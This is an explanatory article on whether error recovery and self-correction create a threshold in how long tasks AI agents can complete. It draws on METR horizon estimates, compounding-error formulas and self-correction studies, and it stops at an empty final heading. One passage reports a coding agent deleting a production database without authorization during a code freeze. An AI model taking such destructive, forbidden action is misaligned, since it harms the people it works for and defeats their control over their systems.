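# Error recovery and self-correction as a threshold for how long a task AI agents can complete

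## Task horizons and the argument for a threshold

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal through many actions and sees the result of each one. The length of task an agent can complete depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and partly on how often it notices and repairs them. Some people who forecast AI progress think that an agent fails most tasks past a certain length until its rate of repair reaches a threshold, above which the limit on length rises very fast or disappears.

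An agent moving a company's billing records from an old database to a new one might need about 400 steps, where a step is one action or decision that can be right or wrong, such as reading a table definition, writing part of a conversion script, changing a query, or running a test. At step 12, the agent decides that capital letters in account codes don't matter and converts every code to lower case. But in the old system, AB7 and ab7 were different customers. The agent's later queries and the test records it makes up also use lower-case codes, so all the tests pass. At step 390, it deletes the old database. Some customers' payments are now mixed together, and no remaining record can be used to separate them. The other 399 steps, judged individually, may have been faultless.

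If the agent had compared the number of customers in the two databases at step 40, it would have seen that the new one had fewer. The repair might have taken ten steps, and the agent would have finished the job despite the error.

### How METR measures a task horizon

An agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, 50% unless otherwise stated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. The number of steps is a poor measure for comparing agents, because one agent can do in a single action what another does in thirty.

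*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The original suite had 170 tasks. One, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes, and a third, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours.

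AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task gave a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each agent's results. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent succeeds at one in three tasks of twice its horizon and at four in five tasks of a quarter of its horizon. Real agents are near that or a little flatter: Kwa and colleagues found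 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The curve uses the logarithm of the time humans take, so every tenfold increase in task length counts as the same increase in difficulty. This is wrong for part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon can rise sharply simply because the agent has reached a range of tasks that are about equally hard, so a sharp rise alone does not establish a threshold.

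The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take humans, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run on its own. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its estimates, an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a human would. Running for a week without achieving anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

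A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of completing each one. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. The outcome varied between attempts only on the rest. The horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks an agent can do at all, and a mistake along the way is only one of the reasons for failing.

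The comparison is with professionals who started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real fixes to make to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The database migration is similar, since the queries depend on what the agent decided about the account codes.

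### How long the horizons are now

In March 2025 the longest horizon, that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about an hour. METR's revised estimates from January 2026 put it at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in under ten months. The 2025 paper had extrapolated its own trend to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

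Task horizons have grown faster since the early years, though the doubling time has not shortened with every new estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 revision gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR changed its tasks between these estimates, so the difference between 89 and 110 days may mean very little.

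The trend is more certain than any single horizon, and the longest horizons are the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of the 31 tasks in that suite expected to take a human eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the November results, says that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from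 another. With an error of that size, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Long time horizons are hard to estimate. In March, Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents would pass 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year, and thought they had already done so on extremely well-specified ones. The 27 hours measured in November is well below that, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

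All these figures describe work that a program can check. On everyday work the horizons look far shorter. Faisal reports estimates that the author and investor Ramez Naam calculated from data OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This is one investor's estimate, reported second-hand, and it gives little evidence about the cause of the gap. Agents may fail to notice errors when no test catches them, or the work may be harder to specify.

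### The argument in five premises

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in task horizons mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts, they found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the change is large. According to the argument for a threshold, the ability to adapt to mistakes can do something the other abilities cannot.

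1. *Long tasks have many steps.* A task that takes a skilled human a week contains many more decisions than one that takes an hour, and in a task that nobody can split up, later decisions rest on earlier ones.

2. *Unrepaired errors compound.* An agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong, and never repairs anything, has about a 2% chance of a clean run through 400 steps. Doubling the length of the task squares that chance, to about one in 3,000.

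3. *Reliable recovery stops the compounding.* Call the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, before they ruin the task, its recovery rate. If the rate is high, most errors cost the agent some extra steps and nothing more. The success of the task then depends on the errors that survive, which may be a small fraction of those the agent makes.

4. *Recovery crosses a critical level at some point.* As models improve, so does their ability to notice and repair errors, and at some value of that ability the agent clears up errors at least as fast as it makes them.

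5. *Beyond that level the horizon grows very fast or without limit.* A longer task still brings more errors, but the agent deals with them as they come. Length by itself no longer makes the task fail.

The first three premises could all be true of an agent whose horizon keeps lengthening smoothly as its recovery improves. Only the fourth and fifth introduce a threshold, because they require the relation between recovery and task length to change at a particular level of recovery.

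One argument for this idea comes from cancer biology. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large animals do not get cancer in proportion to their size. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, so if each cell carried the same risk in both species, whales would die of cancer before they were old enough to breed. Large, long-lived species probably evolved better ways to suppress and repair errors in their cells, though biologists still debate this. In the analogy, an agent's task corresponds to an animal's lifetime, and a ruinous mistake to a tumour. The comparison shows that a system with a huge number of chances to go wrong can last a long time, though not forever, if its repair is good enough. It does not show whether AI models will acquire that kind of repair as they get bigger.

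Another version of the argument comes from forecasters who think that long tasks depend on a few "meta-skills", general abilities such as planning far ahead. They expect that once models have these skills, tasks of a week, a month and a year will become feasible at nearly the same time, because a year's work requires little that a month's work does not. Employers seem to reason this way when they hire someone for years based on a week's trial. Error recovery fits among these meta-skills because an agent uses it throughout any task. This version assumes only that going from a week to ten weeks takes less new skill than going from an hour to ten hours, and does not require an exact balance between errors and repairs.

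These arguments support conclusions of different strength. The strong conclusion is that, at some attainable level of ability, an agent has at least an even chance of completing a task of any length, so its horizon has no limit. Kwa and colleagues briefly allow for something like this when they remark that a future artificial general intelligence "could technically have an infinite time horizon". The weak conclusion is that the horizon always stays finite, but past the threshold the same gain in ability lengthens it far more than before. For example, an improvement that used to double the horizon might multiply it by ten.

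The two versions would look different on METR's chart, which plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against model release dates. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, which never reaches infinity on any date. If the strong version is true and developers reach the critical level, the line has to turn vertical. If the weak version is true, the line should bend upward as models pass the threshold, because the doubling time gets shorter. This assumes that ability keeps improving at a steady pace, since the threshold is a level of ability, not a date. A slowdown in progress could hide the bend. The line could also bend upward without a recovery threshold, for instance if AI had begun to automate AI research, which Kwa and colleagues list among the developments that might speed up the trend.

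## How errors compound, with and without a fixed chance of repair

The second premise, that unrepaired errors compound, is simple algebra. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

P(success) = p^n

The horizon is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to some chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives

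n = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula by assuming that steps are independent and equally risky, so the agent is as likely to get step 390 right as step 12, whatever happened in between. They also assume that the agent never corrects itself, so any error makes the task fail. They use the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments, which a later section covers, show that accuracy does not stay constant.

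For a 50% horizon, ln(s) is −0.693. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very nearly minus the per-step error rate e, so the horizon is about 0.693/e. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9% it has 693, and at 99.99% it has 6,931. To have an even chance of finishing the 400-step database migration, an agent needs a step accuracy of 99.83%. For a 95% chance, it must average no more than one error in about 7,800 steps.

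Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system with a 1% error rate should fail after 100 steps. That figure is the mean, and the median is 69. Half of all runs contain an error by step 69, but a few last for several hundred steps and raise the mean to 100.

Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often an agent finishes a long task without one. Suppose two agents each get 1% of their steps wrong overall. The first makes its errors at random, while the second makes none on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Over 400 steps, the first agent finishes about 2% of its tasks without an error and the second about 50%. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, as the all-or-nothing results of METR's GPT-5 agent on many tasks suggest.

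### LeCun's argument and the replies

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that models of this kind are "doomed". He presented the argument in March 2023 at a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and repeated it a year later in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). In his argument, each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. If e is 1%, a model would get a 500-token answer right less than once in a hundred attempts. He wrote on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

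The writer Gwern replied that models that write out their reasoning can reach a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it. The chance of a correct final answer then falls and rises again, whereas (1−e)^n can only fall as the text gets longer. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay on the dispute, reproduces the exchange.

Much of the disagreement is about what e measures. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and two sentences later corrects this to Canberra. If e is the chance of any wrong token, the formula fails, because "Sydney" did not make the final answer wrong. The formula holds if e is the chance of a token after which the model can no longer reach a correct answer, provided that this chance is the same at every token. But e might then be tiny, and counting a model's visible mistakes would not show how small it is. LeCun's wording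 fits this narrower meaning better, but the argument then lacks evidence that e is large.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, likewise accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions. Miranda proposes a test on systems with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a wrong step and let the language model try again. If a model that allows for recovery from errors fits success at different lengths better than LeCun's formula, (1−e)^n, then the formula describes such systems poorly. The post gives no results for this test.

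In a 2024 interview discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption. By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Its conclusion had not changed, and it still did not mention the assumption that a wrong token is fatal.

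A commenter who sided with LeCun gave a better reason to expect errors to be fatal. A model that learns only by imitating human text rarely sees its own kind of mistake followed by a correction, so it gets little practice at recovering. The commenter doubted that a large enough collection of model mistakes and corrections would ever exist. But reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a reward for good results, exposes the model to its own mistakes and can train it to correct them, as Sinha and colleagues note. The commenter's point therefore applies to models trained only by imitation, and the formula does not take into account how a model was trained.

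Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They separate a few key tokens, such as facts and logical turns, from the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. If the rest almost never go wrong, a model with a 1% error rate on key tokens has a horizon of 69 key tokens. The horizon in total tokens depends on how often key tokens occur. If 9% of tokens are key, the share the paper cites for ordinary text, the horizon is about 770 tokens. If the number of key tokens grows only with the square root of the text's length, it is about 4,760. If the number stops growing at 50, the chance of success never falls below 60%, so the horizon is infinite even without repair.

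This would avoid compounding, but there is little evidence for it. Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark. If the 9% figure holds at every length, it contradicts the hypothesis, because the number of key tokens then grows in proportion to the text. Success would still decay exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. The number of important decisions in an agent's task probably keeps growing too, at least in work like METR's example of debugging a complex system.

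### What small gains in accuracy are worth

LeCun reads the formula as bad news for long outputs. Sinha and colleagues turn it round and ask how accurate each step must become for the horizon to keep doubling. After t doublings from a horizon of one step, the answer is

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

A horizon of 8 steps requires 91.7% accuracy on each step. A horizon of 16 steps requires 95.8%, 32 steps 97.9%, 64 steps 98.9% and 128 steps 99.5%. Each improvement doubles the horizon, although the improvements shrink from about four percentage points to about half a point. On a test of single steps, a model that made the last improvement would seem to have almost stopped getting better.

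The gains in accuracy look small because accuracy cannot go above 100%, but the error rate keeps falling by half. If errors per step were all that limited agents, and tasks that take humans twice as long had twice as many steps, agents would have to cut their error rate about tenfold every year to match METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Sinha and colleagues show that exponential growth in horizons is compatible with shrinking gains in accuracy. The algebra does not show whether developers can keep halving the error rate.

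They also write that horizons rise sharply once accuracy passes a high "threshold", which they put at about 80%. This is a much weaker idea than the threshold in the argument about recovery. An agent with 80% accuracy has a horizon of about three steps, and one with 90% accuracy about seven, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, as it does at 99.99%. The curve appears to take off because the chart has linear axes, and the relation between errors and length doesn't change at 80%.

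Faster progress in accuracy could still make horizons grow superexponentially. Suppose an agent starts at 99% accuracy and gains a tenth of a percentage point every month. Its horizon doubles in the first five months and again in the next two and a half. After ten months the error rate reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. But this requires the last errors to be as easy to eliminate as the first. It also involves no repair, since the agent reaches an infinite horizon by no longer making mistakes.

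### Adding a fixed chance of repair

Now suppose that the agent has a recovery rate of r, and that every error it fails to repair is fatal. Errors happen at a rate of e per step, so fatal errors happen at a rate of e(1−r). This is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. The chance of surviving n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e(1−r))^n

and the 50% horizon is about 0.693/(e(1−r)). With a per-step error rate of 1%, the formula gives these results:

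| Recovery rate | 50% horizon, in steps | Chance of finishing 400 steps | Accuracy with the same horizon but no repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 69 | 2% | 99% |
| 50% | 139 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 693 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 6,931 | 96% | 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 69,300 | 99.6% | 99.999% |

In the 400-step migration, an agent with a 1% error rate makes four errors on average. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it still fails one attempt in three.

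In this model, the horizon depends only on the product e(1−r), so recovery affects it in the same way as accuracy. Repairing 90% of errors extends the horizon exactly as much as making a tenth as many. An agent's success rate at each task length is therefore not enough to tell whether it makes few errors and never checks its work, or makes many and repairs most of them.

Gains in accuracy and recovery multiply, though. If an agent's error rate halved every seven months while its recovery rate stayed the same, its horizon would double every seven months. If the share of errors it failed to repair also began to halve every seven months, the doubling time would drop to three and a half months and stay there. Continued improvement in recovery can therefore speed up the trend without any threshold. METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which fits this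 pattern, but faster progress on accuracy alone would produce the same change.

With a fixed chance of repair, the horizon in this model is infinite only when r is exactly 1. An agent that made errors at 1% of steps and failed to repair just one in a million of them would have a horizon of about 69 million steps.

The weak conclusion is harder to judge because the answer depends on how one measures ability. If one counts percentage points, the same gain in recovery rate adds far more to the horizon when the rate is already high. Going from 50% to 51% adds about three steps, while going from 98% to 99% adds almost 3,500. But the curve steepens gradually, with no particular point where fast growth begins, and the same is true for accuracy. If one instead counts the errors that the agent fails to repair, each halving doubles the horizon, whether the recovery rate starts at 50% or 99%.

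Reliability engineers have long known that the last few unrepaired faults matter a lot. A system with duplicated equipment should fail only after two faults, but in practice some faults can usually bring it down on their own. Arnold (1973) showed that even a small number of such faults can severely shorten the average time to failure.

If an agent cannot detect one in fifty of its errors, it can recover from at most 98% of them. By the same arithmetic, with a 1% error rate, its horizon is then at most about 3,500 steps, however good it becomes at repairing the errors it does detect. The lower-case account codes in the migration could be such an error, since every test the agent wrote contained the same mistake.

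### A million steps by voting

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to show how far a system can get by catching errors at every step. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes more than a million moves. Their system asked a language model for each move separately, repeating the question until one answer led every other by a set number of votes.

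Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, it is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

With 99% accuracy and a lead of one, which means taking the first answer, the error rate per step is 1%. A lead of two reduces it to about one in 9,800, and a lead of three to about one in 970,000. The horizon grows from 69 steps to about 6,800 and then to about 670,000. With a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model whose error rate was well below 1%, the system completed the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

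One can describe voting as making each step more accurate or as repairing errors before they reach the puzzle. Both descriptions give the same rate of fatal errors, and therefore the same horizon. The horizon is still finite for any fixed vote lead. Longer tasks need a larger lead to keep the same chance of success, but the lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one.

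The puzzle suited this method unusually well because the prompt for each move contained the full strategy and the disks' current positions, so the model did not have to remember or discover anything. Still, the errors were not fully independent. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this correlation by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Voting cannot remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. If most attempts at the migration would have converted the account codes to lower case, more votes would only have confirmed the mistake.

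### Recovery rates in practice

Recovery rates measured so far are well below those that produce very long horizons in the table. *GTAGym* (2026), a set of tests in which agents play a video game, found that agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors, or 31.7%. An agent counted as recovered if it finished the task within ten decisions or made fresh progress twice in a row. Unclear cases counted as failures, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. In the model, a 31.7% recovery rate lengthens the horizon by less than half compared with no repair.

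The recovery rate also depends on how much work the agent has to do, which a fixed r leaves out. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark that combines skills into long tasks, agents that failed a check on a goal passed it within the next three checks 84.4% of the time on the smallest workloads and 69.6% of the time on workloads about sixteen times as large. Allowing seven checks raised both rates by about three and a half points, so the gap barely changed. All five models did worse on the largest workloads. With a 1% error rate, 84.4% recovery would give a horizon of about 440 steps, and 69.6% would give about 230. Estimating r from short tasks would therefore make long ones look easier than they are. These rates cover only failures that a check caught, so they are weak evidence about unnoticed errors.

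The model also leaves out the time and extra steps that repair takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. At a 1% error rate and 90% recovery, an agent fails about 2% of the time over twenty steps and about 8% over eighty. The sixty extra steps can themselves contain errors that need repair. Other models have a real threshold because they include these steps.

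## What it takes to recover from an error

The recovery rate r packs several requirements into one number. An agent recovers from an error only if the error is still reversible and the agent notices it, finds its cause and repairs it. When any link in this chain breaks, the error stays. If finding the cause counts as part of the repair, the recovery rate is

r = P(reversible) × P(noticed) × P(repaired)

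where each probability applies only to the errors that got through the links before it.

Suppose that 95% of an agent's errors are reversible, that it notices 90% of those, and that it repairs 90% of the ones it notices. Its recovery rate is then 77%. Out of 1,000 errors, 50 are irreversible, the agent misses 95, and it notices about 85 more but fails to repair them. At a per-step error rate of 1%, its horizon is about 300 steps. Perfect noticing would raise that to about 480. Perfect repair as well would raise it to about 1,390, with only the irreversible errors still limiting it. To reach a recovery rate of 99%, the three percentages would have to average about 99.7%.

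### Avoiding, retrying and restarting

Reading the documentation before acting lowers an agent's error rate but doesn't change its recovery rate. Agents often act before reading it. In one METR task, a file on the agent's computer explained how to use a programming interface. Kwa and colleagues found that agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error message, so they were recovering from mistakes they could have avoided.

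Blind retrying means repeating an action, or a slight variation of it, without finding out why it failed. It works when the failure was due to chance, such as a dropped connection. Otherwise it mostly wastes steps. In METR's transcripts, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a misplaced backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the resulting error without understanding it, and gave up. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies the encoding.

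An agent can also discard its work and start again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when it rewrote a whole file after several failed attempts to patch it. Starting again is sensible for a single file, but it is impractical for a long task because the number of steps grows too quickly. An agent that errs on 1% of steps, notices each error immediately and restarts would need about 5,500 steps on average to finish a 400-step task, and about 310,000 to finish an 800-step task. If it instead repaired each error in ten steps, the 400-step task would take only about 40 extra steps. Restarting also can't restore anything the agent has destroyed.

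### Three errors in one migration

Different errors in the database migration can make different steps of recovery fail. If the agent leaves a comma out of a query, the database rejects the query, changes nothing, and returns a message with the position of the mistake. The agent is then almost certain to notice, find and repair the error. It could make dozens of errors like this without much effect on the result.

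Suppose an agent copies amounts from a database that stores them in cents to one that stores them in dollars, and doesn't convert them. A bill for $45 becomes a bill for $4,500. Every query runs, and the agent's tests all pass because they only check that the numbers in the two databases match. To notice the mistake, the agent needs something else to compare with, such as an old invoice or a description of the column. At first, the agent can repair the error by dividing every amount by 100. Once customers have made new payments, the column holds both correct and incorrect amounts, and the agent must work out which rows to divide. A latent error, one that nobody has noticed yet, can become harder to repair the longer it lasts.

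Finally, suppose the agent deletes the payments table, thinking it is a test copy, and there is no backup. It may notice within a second and know exactly what it did, but it cannot recover. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database without authorization during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

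Whether an error is reversible can depend on when the agent notices it. In the original example, the lower-case account codes from step 12 were reversible until the agent deleted the old database at step 390, which made the error fatal. An agent that is slow to notice its errors will therefore have more irreversible ones.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting errors. If a correct run and a faulty run leave exactly the same record, no checker that reads only the record can classify both correctly, and adding more checkers that read the same record does not help. Their example is a reference to a scientific paper that does not exist. The reference can list authors, a title, a journal and a year, so only a search of the literature will expose it. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited such a work. The proof is about whether a system has drifted from its goal, but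 it also applies to the mistake with cents and dollars, since a column of numbers looks the same in either unit. An agent in that position can't be certain, but it can still make a good guess, and it might well find it odd that a small customer owes $4,500.

### When checking does harm

The formula for r leaves out false alarms. A checker may flag a correct step, and the agent may then replace it with a wrong one.

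Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 20 of them wrong. Its checker catches 90% of the errors, which is 18, but also flags 5% of the 980 correct steps, which is 49. If the agent spoils half of those 49, it adds about 24 errors. Even if it repairs all 18 errors it caught, it ends up with about 26 errors, more than the 20 it began with. Repeating the check does not help, because if the same rates apply on every pass, the number of errors settles at about 27.

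With these numbers, checking does more good than harm only if the checker flags fewer than about 3.7% of correct steps. For an agent that makes a tenth as many errors (two in 1,000 steps), the limit falls below 0.4%. As an agent gets more accurate, it has fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to spoil, so a checker that used to help can start to do more harm than good.

### Correcting without outside feedback

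Most research on self-correction tests a simpler situation than the one an agent faces. A language model answers a question, and the researchers ask it to review its answer without any new information. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems using only their own feedback. Some reported successes had relied on the correct answers, for example to stop the model from revising an answer that was already right. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that no earlier work had shown prompted models succeeding with their own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

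More recent experiments give a better idea of which tasks those are. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions from the BBEH benchmark, expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and word games. In a SAT puzzle, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every part of a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. On BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a critique of its first answer before revising it.

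Stav and colleagues report the corrected and the spoiled answers as shares of all answers. On that measure, no model spoiled more than 2.1% on SAT or 13.25% on the other two tests. The damage looks much larger as a share of the answers that were right to begin with:

| Test and model | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
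| SAT, Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 65% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 94% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 25% | 3% | 85% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 16% | 27% | 35% |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers on HLE, it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still improved because it had eight times as many wrong answers to correct. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Reviewing this way would ruin a long task, where nearly all of an agent's steps are right before it reviews them.

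Revision worked far better on SAT problems, where it removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and made almost no correct answers wrong. Within BBEH, revision also helped more on the kinds of question where a model could easily check the answer. The correlation between checkability and improvement was 0.65, though other AI models rated how checkable each kind was. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

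The experiment did not compare revision with sampling more answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. But a second attempt alone would not explain why the models almost never changed a correct SAT solution to an incorrect one. Revision seems to work when models can test an answer against an explicit rule. An agent can sometimes create such a rule for itself, like the comparison of customer numbers in the migration.

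### Why models miss their own errors

A model may know enough to catch an error and still miss it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled errors in their own output and identical errors in outside text. Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, nearly two-thirds of the errors that the models could correct in outside text went uncorrected in their own output. On a set of school maths problems, the models used words that usually introduce a correction far more often when the error came from outside. Making a model continue with "But" or "However" restored some of the missing corrections. The likely cause is that training data contains few examples of writers correcting mistakes, so training on corrections might help.

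If that is right, an agent could have a fresh copy of the model review its work. *Cross-Context Review* recommends this, on the hypothesis that the copy will treat the work as someone else's, but it does not measure whether the blind spot goes away. A fresh copy would probably help with a slip in the conversion script, but it would not detect that the old amounts were in cents without the old documentation.

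Finding the cause of an error is a separate difficulty. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models reason in distinct steps, identify the first wrong one, and continue from just before it. Corrections succeeded two to four times as often when the retained steps had no errors as when they had one. Smaller models missed the first error more often, so more of their repairs started from faulty work. An agent that sees wrong balances at step 200 and blames the query at step 180 would also start its repair from faulty work if the mistake was at step 12. It may fix the balances and leave the cause in place.

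Stronger models do not always repair a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured separately how well models detect, locate and correct errors. The weaker models it tested, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that strong models no longer make shallow errors, and the deep ones that remain are hard to correct. It also found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and Claude only 10%, so detection does not simply follow general ability either.

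The results from Stav and colleagues partly agree. On the open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its wrong answers, while the four weaker models corrected between 14% and 24%. But Gemini had far fewer wrong answers, and it changed less than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7% to 25% for the others. On SAT it corrected every error it made. A model's recovery rate can therefore fall as the model improves, if the errors that disappear are the ones that are easy to correct. The horizon can still grow, because the rate of uncorrected errors, e(1−r), can fall even as r falls.

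### What tests and tools add

An agent can check its work by compiling the code, running a test, querying the database or looking something up, rather than only rereading it. These checks give the model information it did not have, and they help at several stages of recovery. A failed test reveals an error, a compiler usually gives the line where it occurred, and rerunning the test shows whether the repair worked. A reliable test also raises few false alarms, so the agent has less reason to change correct steps.

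Stav and colleagues point out that when a model improves with outside feedback, this does not prove that it can recognize its own mistakes. The distinction matters for understanding models, but less for task horizons, because an agent that finishes a task with a compiler's help has still finished it.

The advantage of feedback is hard to quantify. In *SkillHorizon*, agents recovered from between 70% and 84% of failed checks, while models answering HLE questions without feedback corrected between 10% and 19% of their wrong answers. The difference is in the expected direction, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback because *SkillHorizon* tests practical work and HLE consists of expert exam questions.

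Outside feedback covers only what somebody thought to check. A compiler, for example, accepts a program that confuses cents with dollars. Tests are weakest when they are based on the agent's misunderstanding, as they were with the lower-case account codes. Counting the customers would have revealed that error because the count in the old database did not depend on the agent's assumption.

### Where feedback is unclear

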